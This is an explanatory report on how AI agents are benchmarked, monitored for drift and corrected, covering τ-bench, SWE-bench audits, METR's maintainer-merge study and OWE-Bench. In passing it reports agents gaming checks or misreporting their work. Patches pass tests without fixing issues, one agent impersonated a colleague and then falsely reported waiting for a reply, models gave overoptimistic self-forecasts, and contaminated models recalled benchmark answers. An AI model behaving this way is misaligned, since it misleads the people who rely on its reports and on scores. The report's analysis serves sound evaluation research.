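# Evaluating, monitoring and correcting AI agents in real use

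## How agents are tested, monitored and corrected

An AI agent is a language model that acts in several steps through tools such as a browser, a code editor or a company database. Businesses use agents to write software, do office work and answer customers. They usually choose an agent by its score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, and then use it with customers, documents and rules that were not in the benchmark. After that, someone has to notice when the agent's work gets worse and correct it. The usual methods are to train the model further or rewrite its instructions. Another is to record each correction in a fixed form and store it where the agent can reuse it, but how often that works better has to be tested.

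An agent that handles refunds for an online shop might get a message from a customer whose kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, confirms the customer's identity, checks the request against the shop's refund policy, and then either issues a refund through a payment tool or explains why it can't. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results from one such run. The *harness* around the model consists of the system prompt with its standing instructions, the tools, the memory, the settings, and the code that decides what text the model sees at each step. A shop that changes the harness has a different agent, even if the model stays the same. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, therefore treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together.

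### From a task to a score

Before letting the agent handle real money, the shop would probably look at *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test that the company Sierra built for customer-service agents. One set of tasks gives the agent an artificial shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders, fifteen tools and a written policy, and a second set covers an airline. Another language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. In one script, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but if only one of these is possible, wants whichever saves the most money. The designers revised each script until the policy allowed exactly one outcome.

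The *grader* is whatever decides whether a task was done. In τ-bench it is a short program that compares the final state of the database with the correct one and checks that the agent told the customer the required facts. Checking the database catches an agent that writes "your refund is on its way" without issuing one. But as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm has broken the policy and still passes. A worse problem is that when the policy forbids a refund, the correct final database is the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing will produce it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites an earlier audit which found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes.

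Other graders include unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly), human reviewers, and a language model working from a rubric, known as an *LLM judge*. In a refund test sketched in Anthropic's guide, a program checks that the refund went through, that it was no more than 100, and that the agent verified the customer's identity, while an LLM judge assesses whether the agent was clear and sympathetic. Graders can be too harsh as well as too lax. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it did not exactly match "96.124991…". After Anthropic's staff fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

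*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared official results on four tool-use benchmarks with the judgment of three experts who read the complete traces. Bhavsar's *Evaluating AI Agents on Tool Calling and Planning*, a guide from the software company Splunk, summarises what appears to be the same audit. It reports that the automatic grader and the experts disagreed on 18.5% of 496 tasks, and that 23 runs of one benchmark in an identical configuration gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. With that much variation, choosing between two agents five points apart on that benchmark would be close to guessing.

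Even with a perfect grader, a score may not measure what people say it measures. The degree to which it does is called *construct validity*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of validity. *Contamination*, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, also threatens validity because it lets a model score well by recall.

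The practical worry with the refund agent is that the shop's conditions differ from the test's. In the original τ-bench, the policy fits in the prompt, and by March 2026 the better text agents solved about 85% of the older tasks. Sierra's later *𝜏³-Bench* added a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, and the best model tested at the time, GPT-5.2, solved about 25%. Even when given exactly the right documents, it solved only 40%, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. Bhavsar puts the leading newer models at 45 to 55%. A shop with a sprawling help centre would therefore have learned little from the 85% score, even though both tests are of customer service agents.

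### What a single success rate hides

If a task takes 50 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 69 steps, the chance falls just below half.

The same multiplication applies to repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds in 80% of attempts will, if attempts are independent, succeed five times running with probability 0.8^5, about 33%. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, *pass^k*: the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, run a task *n* times, count the *c* successes, and divide the number of ways to pick *k* successes by the number of ways to pick *k* attempts:

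pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With three successes in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs are both successes, so pass^2 is 50%. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, so it rises as *k* grows, while pass^k falls. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several patches and keep one that works. A customer asking for a refund gets only one attempt, and the shop needs the agent to succeed again for the next customer with the same problem.

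Neither calculation fits the data exactly, because both assume an independence that doesn't hold. For repeated attempts, GPT-4o, the best model in the original τ-bench experiments, solved 61% of the retail tasks on a single try and had a pass^8 of just under 25%. That is a poor result, but independent attempts would have given only about 2% (0.61^8). The gap arises because some tasks are easy for the agent and others nearly hopeless. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share a hidden condition such as task difficulty, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power *k*, and the two are equal only if that condition makes no difference. In the extreme case, an agent with an 80% average always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass^5 is 80%, not the 33% that independence would give.

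Real agents' failures are partly random and partly determined by the task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In 83% of cases, all the runs of a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The difference is worth money to the shop. If failures cluster on, say, orders paid with two gift cards, staff can handle those orders themselves, but no such rule will help if failures are random.

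Steps within a task also depend on one another. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it, which makes p^N too pessimistic, or one mistake may lead to others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an early coding agent whose edits to files eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit, though some of that gap may reflect harder files. The paper also works through a toy model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing a hidden error, and each step taken with a hidden error has a 5% chance of ruining the run. About one run in ten survives 100 steps if the agent can't recover, compared with about six in ten if it has a 25% chance per step of catching the error. The parameters are invented, but the results suggest that an agent's ability to catch its own errors can matter as much as how rarely it makes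 them.

Researchers still disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a human, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord has since abandoned that view and concluded that the rate declines during a task. Zhao replies that the usual data cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, gives the same declining curve. In Zhao's own experiments, two open models were less accurate on the same first steps when they were asked for twice as many steps in total. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. So "99% per step" is not a fixed property of an agent, and measuring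 it on short refunds may overstate the agent's reliability on long ones.

Readers can't check any of this from most published results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only single-attempt success, too often from one run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over that period, accuracy climbed but overall reliability improved only a little. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules, but they were still inconsistent from one run to the next. On τ-bench, every model's most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund.

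### Four kinds of drift

Even after testing all this, a shop knows only how the agent worked on the day of the test. *Drift* is a change over time in how, or how well, a deployed agent works, whatever the cause. There are at least four kinds.

**The inputs change.** The shop starts selling furniture, and customers now write about wardrobes that arrived missing a door. The policy and the agent are the same, but more of the requests are of a kind the agent handles badly. Performance can also drop when only the phrasing changes. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models remained sensitive to rewording of the same instruction.

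**The right answer changes.** Suppose a shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14. Its agent should now refuse a request on day 20 that it should have approved last month. An experiment by Yao and colleagues shows why an agent might miss this change. When they removed the policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks, where it had relied mostly on common sense. An agent like that could keep giving the common-sense answer after the rule changes.

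**The system changes.** The provider may update the model, an engineer may trim the system prompt, or the payment tool may start returning amounts in cents. A *regression* is a loss of quality caused by a change to the model, the harness or the serving system. Most of the models Rabanser and colleagues tested performed well despite renamed fields and failing tools, but the tests covered only some of the changes a live system goes through.

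**Behaviour changes within one long session.** If a customer with four orders chats for an hour and the agent picks up the wrong order number in the third message, everything afterwards rests on that mistake. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original mistake. The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run and surfaced much later. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model annotated the traces, reading each one only once. In one case they describe, from a simulated software company, an agent needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was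 waiting for a reply.

Each kind of change needs a different method of detection. Anthropic recommends a *regression suite*, a set of tasks the agent already passes nearly every time, which engineers rerun to catch any decline. This works well when a model or tool changes. It misses problems with the wardrobes because none of its tasks include them. After a policy change, its results are misleading because the answer key still has the 30-day window, so correct refusals are marked as failures until someone rewrites it. Live traces include the wardrobes but have no answer key. Researchers have proposed automatic drift detectors to narrow that gap, but for now people do much of the work by reading samples of traces.

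### The signal and the place of a correction

Suppose a shop's agent refunds a kettle on day 40 under the old 30-day policy. What the shop learns about the mistake and where it puts the correction are separate questions, but discussions of how to improve agents often treat them as one.

A thumbs-down gives little information, because it shows only that someone was unhappy. In this case the customer probably never gives one, because they have the money and are delighted. Anthropic's guide describes user feedback as sparse and self-selected, and adds that users rarely explain why something failed. A member of staff can provide much more information by writing a diagnosis, in this case that the agent counted the 30 days from the customer's first message instead of from delivery, and that it should have refused and offered a repair.

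The shop can then make the correction in several places. Changing the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, may alter how it handles refunds generally, but nobody can read the correction there, and the shop loses it if it switches to another model. A line in the prompt is quick to add and easy to read, but it competes with every other line for the model's attention. A note in memory helps only if the harness retrieves it at the right moment. A rule outside the model can hold any refund after day 30 for human approval. The shop could also rebuild the refund tool so that it works out the date itself and returns an error when the window has closed. τ-bench enforces some rules through its tools, which reject a payment method missing from the customer's profile, but leaves others to the agent, such as working out the baggage allowance in the airline tasks. Finally, the shop can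 turn the day-40 kettle case into a test, which doesn't fix the agent but shows whether the fix worked and whether it lasts.

The three remedies fit onto these two axes as follows.

| Remedy | Signal it usually starts from | Where the correction goes |
|---|---|---|
| *Retraining*: changing the weights with new data or rewards | Often ratings or pass/fail results in bulk; can be written diagnoses | Weights |
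| *Re-prompting*: rewriting the instructions by hand and trying again | Someone's reading of a few failures, often unrecorded | Prompt |
| *Structured feedback*: recording what went wrong, where, and what should happen instead | A written diagnosis in a fixed form | Memory, rules, tests or tools; sometimes the prompt, or training data |

The overlap in the last row makes the remedies hard to compare. If storing written diagnoses in memory works better than retraining on thumbs-downs, the advantage may come mostly from the diagnoses rather than from storing them. A fair trial would train one copy of the refund agent on the same diagnoses that the other copy keeps in memory, then test both on the next customer with a 40-day-old kettle.

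## SWE-bench scores and what maintainers would merge

Software is a good place to check whether an agent's score carries over to real work. The main coding benchmarks take their tasks from real projects, so researchers can ask the projects' maintainers whether they would accept the agent's code.

### From a GitHub issue to a benchmark task

*SWE-bench*, a benchmark released in 2023, is built from 12 Python projects that keep their code on the website GitHub. A user who finds a fault in a project opens an *issue* describing it. Somebody writes a change to the code, called a *patch*, and submits it as a *pull request*. The project's *maintainers* review the request, often ask for revisions, and *merge* the patch into the project once they are satisfied.

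SWE-bench pairs 2,294 issues with the pull requests that resolved them, and resets the code to just before each fix. In one task, a user reports that the diagrams drawn by pylint, a code checker, ignore type hints, so an argument declared as text doesn't appear as `a : String` as it should. The agent gets the issue and the old code and has to write a patch. The patch must then pass every test in two sets that the agent can't see. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once a patch fixes the issue. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else.

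Some of these tasks were unfair. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes vague issue texts, tests that required details nobody had mentioned, and tests that failed because of how the computer was set up. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each one. The result was *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 tasks with real code, automatic scoring and a human check. AI companies were soon reporting scores on it with most major releases. By June 2026 the top score was 95.0%, by Claude Fable 5, according to leaderboards that the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) collected.

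In a real project, a maintainer still has to want the agent's code after it passes the tests. A SWE-bench score is based only on the tests, so it can overstate the share of real issues the agent could deal with.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush of METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge patches written by AI models. They recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged.

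METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue, and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written it. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave a reason. For the main analysis, the only AI patches they saw were those that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. This would understate the agents' performance if good patches had failed the tests, so METR also had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue.

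METR included the human patches to measure how consistent the maintainers were. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

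On average, the five models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, which divides the merge rate by 0.68 to allow for how often maintainers turn down human work, the gap was 34.9 points. If *m* is the average unadjusted merge rate, then *m*/0.68 − *m* = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7, so *m* is about 23%. The average test score was therefore about 58%, and the average adjusted merge rate about 33%. The maintainers turned down about six in ten of the patches that passed the tests, or about four in ten after the adjustment. METR summarises this share as "roughly half".

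The adjustment is reasonable but rough, because it assumes that maintainers are as strict about a good AI patch as about a good human one. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections to the human patches must have been small. METR therefore tried a more generous standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still about half of their scores on the tests.

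Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality (such as verbose code or ignoring the project's conventions), for breaking other code, and for failing to fix the issue. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where it had passed without properly solving the problem. The share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, but many of its failures were now due to badly written code rather than failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models on code quality.

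Some of these failures matter more than others. A reviewer can explain a naming convention in one line, and the agent can probably follow it next time. A patch that passes the tests without fixing the issue is more worrying, because a team that relied on tests would have shipped it. *SWE-Gate* (2026) reached a similar result without a panel of reviewers. It turned requirements that maintainers had raised in code review into separate tests, and found that many patches that worked as requested still failed them.

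METR also asked whether merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, and here the evidence is weak.

| Results included | Gap between test score and adjusted merge rate | Extra points per year gained by the test score (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All three projects | 24.2 points | 9.6 (5.5) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 points | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 points | 21.4 (7.6) |
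| pytest only | 43.1 points | 23.7 (10.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 points | 4.1 (12.1) |

Every row has a gap between the test score and the merge rate, but in scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster than the test score, and among leading models the difference between the two trends is far smaller than its standard error. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, went further and argued that merge rates had been flat for over a year, because a constant predicted them better than a rising line. That is a lot to conclude from only five models, one of them unusually weak on code quality. The post also mentions claims that newer models had since taken another step up.

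The gap can also be expressed in terms of *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when the tests were used to judge success and about 8 minutes when maintainers judged it. METR is more confident that the difference is large than it is in the exact figures, because few tasks in SWE-bench Verified take a person very long.

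The agents had one attempt and saw no review comments, while a human contributor normally revises until the maintainer is satisfied, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. It also thinks better prompting could remove many of the complaints. The study used one harness and a quarter of Verified's projects, and its newest model dates from September 2025. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and might have recognised human patches that are now part of their own code. Repeating the study with agents that receive the maintainers' comments and a second try would be especially useful, because it would show how much of the gap ordinary feedback and revision can close.

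### Strict tests and thin tests

METR's study was mainly about patches that pass. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of tasks that models kept failing. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 82 tasks (59.4%).

The pylint task is one of them. The developer who originally fixed the diagrams added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. An agent could draw every diagram correctly, call its function something else, and fail with an import error. OpenAI found tests like these, which require one particular implementation, in 35.5% of the audited tasks. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one pull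 request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues at once. The task describes only the last of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often failed even when they fixed the issue described.

Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of Verified, so an agent with no inside knowledge should struggle to score much above 84%. Claude Fable 5's score of 95% implies about 25 failures if it covers all 500 tasks. Even if all of them were on faulty tasks, the model passed about 57 others that OpenAI's reviewers had thought extremely difficult or impossible. Perhaps the reviewers underestimated how much a strong model can guess from a project's conventions. Contamination is the other obvious explanation, and OpenAI found signs of it in several earlier models.

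OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 spend 15 turns per task trying to get three models to reveal details they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a comment in another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

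OpenAI picked these examples because they were strong, and they prove only that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but does not estimate how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also competes with Anthropic, which had led this benchmark for most of its history, though OpenAI exposed its own model first. The research group Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in *SWE-bench Verified* contained errors, and its page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

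OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* instead, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Its tasks are generally longer, and OpenAI's contamination check had found fewer and milder cases there, with no model able to reproduce a complete fix. But the best scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited it as well, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Engineers judged 249 of them broken, with five reviewing each task, while a separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since nobody inspected the other 445 tasks as closely.

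The harness also adds uncertainty to a Pro score. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran the same models in a bare terminal and in OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% in the terminal and 50.7% in Codex. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% and 52.1%, so the choice of harness reversed their order.

Faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro can lower an agent's score by being too strict and rejecting correct patches, or raise it by checking too little and accepting wrong or unfinished ones. OpenAI's engineers identified tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and its agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The audit judged tasks rather than individual passes, so it could not show how many passes were undeserved.

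Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, retested patches that had passed their benchmark's tests. An AI agent read each task description, listed its requirements, and wrote new tests for anything the patch might have missed. A new test counted only if the project's own fix passed it and a second agent agreed that the description called for the tested behaviour. Across five benchmarks, including Verified and Pro, 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%) failed at least one of these tests, which lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

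One of those patches was for a small programming language. The agent had to let users assign values to list positions at regular intervals, including backwards. The official tests always copied values from a separate list. If a user reverses a list by assigning it to itself backwards, the agent's code overwrites some values before reading them, so the list 1, 2, 3 would become 1, 2, 1.

The weakness is widespread, since *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of Verified's 500 tasks. But *TestJack*'s 33.2% is not the agents' true success rate either, because its method looks only for undeserved passes and does not count good patches that the tests wrongly failed. The two kinds of error may not cancel out. METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue in 27, while OpenAI found overly strict tests in about a third of the tasks it audited, and neither sample was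 random. Even if the errors balanced in the total, they would favour different agents, because the strict test helps a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` and the thin test helps a careless one.

### The requests that users write

Even if its tests were perfect, SWE-bench would still give agents more detailed requests than users usually do. Each task starts from a GitHub issue, which may include steps for reproducing the fault, software versions, and what the user expected to happen. For *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 opening requests from a public collection of real coding sessions, keeping only those that asked for a definite piece of work. In 88% of them, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and Pro were that sparse.

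They then took 381 tasks from the two benchmarks, shortened their descriptions to match what users provide, and rewrote them in a casual style, leaving the code and tests unchanged. All seven models they tried solved fewer tasks, by 6.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which cost about two and a half times as much per task. A team choosing by the original scores might have paid more for a model that was no better on the requests its staff would write.

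By adding or removing one kind of information at a time, Kim and colleagues also showed what the agents were missing. The casual wording made no consistent difference. For bug fixes, removing the reproduction steps, software versions and other details lowered scores by 1.8 points altogether, and removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points. For new features, the most useful addition was the reason the user wanted the feature. Only 5% of real requests contained either the desired behaviour or this reason.

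Some of the lost points may not be the agent's fault. If a user says only that a function crashes on empty input, returning an empty result and showing a clear error message are both sensible fixes, but the hidden tests may accept only one. In real use the agent could ask, or the user could correct a wrong guess, but the experiment allowed neither. Kim and colleagues also left out the strongest models of the time, which might guess better. The result is still relevant to corrections as well as first requests. Structured feedback includes a field for what should happen instead, and in this experiment that information helped far more than extra detail about what went wrong.

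Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a similarly named benchmark that tests agents on private code licensed from companies, where contamination is much less likely. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, too few to measure small differences between models reliably, but 38.8% is far below the 95% an earlier Fable scored on Verified.

### Newer models and real merges

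For models from late 2026, the closest thing to METR's study is *FrontierCode*, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are *blockers*, which a patch must meet for the maintainer to merge it. A patch that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which criteria it meets and how they are weighted. Unit tests check some criteria, and an LLM judges others.

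In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes where warnings go, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer would not merge the code until this was fixed. A test of the program's current output would not have caught the problem.

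In October 2026, Cognition released a harder version of the benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. It also separated models that had scored similarly before. Opus 5.5's lead over Meta's Muse Wonder grew from 7.6 points on the previous version (54.6% against 47.0%) to 21 points.

These scores differ from merge rates because a patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for style. A maintainer applying these rules would therefore accept at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches, and probably more. FrontierCode also appears to be stricter than the projects themselves. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the patch that the project originally merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle cases that the original had missed. Opus 5.5's acceptance rate in ordinary review may therefore be higher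 than its score. Given this strictness, a human baseline like METR's 68% would help, but Cognition doesn't provide one.

*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects on GitHub merged 73.5% of agents' pull requests for reorganising Python code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an earlier finding that projects merged most pull requests written with Claude Code. A person had revised nearly half of these before they were merged, whereas nobody revised the work of METR's agents.

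However, a raw merge rate depends on whether code is reviewed as well as on its quality. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, initially, more than half of agents' pull requests in the projects it studied were merged without any review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the rate for people's pull requests. High merge rates from 2025 may therefore partly reflect a lack of review.

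Prejudice can lead maintainers to reject AI-written code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) records rejections made because a maintainer objected to AI code on principle, or merely because something looked machine-made. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept a reorganisation of code that had passed its automatic checks. When the author was an AI, 146 gave a lower rating than for a human author and 21 gave a higher one. The maintainers in METR's small study didn't know who had written each patch, although they may sometimes have guessed. This makes the study more informative about quality than some much larger counts.

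Merging also doesn't show that the code was good. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed code in 182 projects after it was in use. Compared with people's code, agents' code did not need more maintenance across the board, but a larger share of its maintenance was fixing faults, and it introduced more security weaknesses.

### Whether agents save developers time

An agent whose patches need revision can still be useful if revising them takes less time than starting from scratch. METR tested this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to speed them up. The best models at the time solved 40–52%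 of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR later wrote that the gap between what passes tests and what maintainers would merge makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

That result comes from the tools of early 2025 and is a poor guide to later ones. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect on time.

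METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, for fear that random assignment would forbid using it. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) still concludes that more recent models probably speed developers up materially, and METR is redesigning the trial to find out by how much.

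## Agents that can see or recognise the test

SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent. In real use, an agent usually has some tests or examples to check itself against, and it can revise its work until they all pass. The people using it care more about how it handles later cases. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an agent's success on the cases it can see carries over to new ones.

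### Visible and hidden cases

OWE-Bench is a set of 26 engineering tasks that experts wrote for the company Mercor. They include making a database faster, designing an electric aircraft and forecasting storm surges. The agent gets a starting solution, documentation and some cases to develop against. It then has between 4 and 18 hours to improve the solution. There is no pass mark, so the agent has to decide what to test and when to stop. After it submits, an isolated program scores its work on hidden cases.

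The tasks measure different things, such as speed, cost or accuracy, so Cole and colleagues converted the results to a common scale. If *r* is the submission's raw score, *b* is the score of the starting point and *c* is an estimate of the best achievable score, then:

score = (r − b) / (c − b), limited to the range from 0% to 100%

For 21 of the tasks, they scored each submission twice with this formula, once on the visible cases and once on the hidden ones. They call the difference the *deployment gap*. Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task, and the gap averaged 18 points. The three strongest models scored 64% on the visible cases and 48% on the hidden ones. Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35 points, compared with 10 to 22 for every other model, and ranking by the visible cases would have moved it from eighth place to fifth.

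After each run, Cole and colleagues gave the model a log of what it had done and asked it to forecast both scores. On average, the models forecast a gap of only 5.5 points. They also gave a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the hidden score. The score was inside that range in 55% of runs and below it in 44%, so nearly all the misses were forecasts that were too high. In about half the runs, the agent had noted that its work might not carry over to new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were just as overoptimistic.

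### What causes the gap

In one task, drawing-to-CAD, the agent must write a program that turns drawings of machined parts into editable 3D models. The drawings show each part from several angles but give no measurements. The agent can practise on example drawings that come with the correct parts, and its score depends on how well the program rebuilds other parts.

Gemini 4 Argon's best attempt rebuilt two of the example parts perfectly but failed on a hidden flange and a hidden bracket, although the examples had included the same kinds of part. Its program made the flange's outline too large and cut back the top edge, scoring 0.14 out of 1. The bracket had a leaning upright, but the program produced a short, straight block and scored 0. The program never had to handle those details in the examples. Of the fourteen models, Argon ranked first on the visible parts in this task and seventh on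 the hidden ones.

Of the final programs that six models submitted for this task and a similar one using 3D scans, 92% checked the part they had built against the drawing or scan. When Cole and colleagues disabled this check in GPT-6.1 Sol's programs, scores fell by 0.47 on the visible parts and by 0.26 on the hidden ones. So the check helped with new parts, but less than with the parts Sol had practised on.

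Cole and colleagues also sorted the 21 tasks by how the hidden cases related to the visible ones. A few tasks with very large gaps raise the averages, so the medians are useful too.

| Relation between hidden and visible cases | Tasks | Average gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 9 | 10.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Visible cases come with their answers | 4 | 20.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Different by design | 8 | 23.8 points | 14.0 points |

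The gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden cases seems to come more from a change in what the cases test than from memorising. If agents were mainly memorising the visible cases, the gap should be large even when the hidden cases are similar, but on five of the nine tasks with similar cases it was at most 3.1 points. The two largest gaps, 67 and 70 points, came from tasks that required a solution to work somewhere new: detecting faulty bearings in unfamiliar machines, and filling in cloud-covered areas of satellite images from new regions. The models predicted gaps of only 15 to 18 points on those two tasks.

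Two of the tasks with similar cases fit this explanation less well. The gap was 25 points for speeding up MicroPython, a version of the Python language for very small computers, and 54 points for compressing a record of database changes. In the MicroPython attempts that Cole and colleagues examined, GPT-6.1 Sol sped up individual practice programs instead of the core of the language, which is close to memorising the test. In the database task, Claude Opus 5.5 did not try its solution on larger, unfamiliar workloads. Both are software tasks, where a single wrong output can reduce the whole score to zero. About one software attempt in seven passed every visible check and then scored zero on the hidden workloads.

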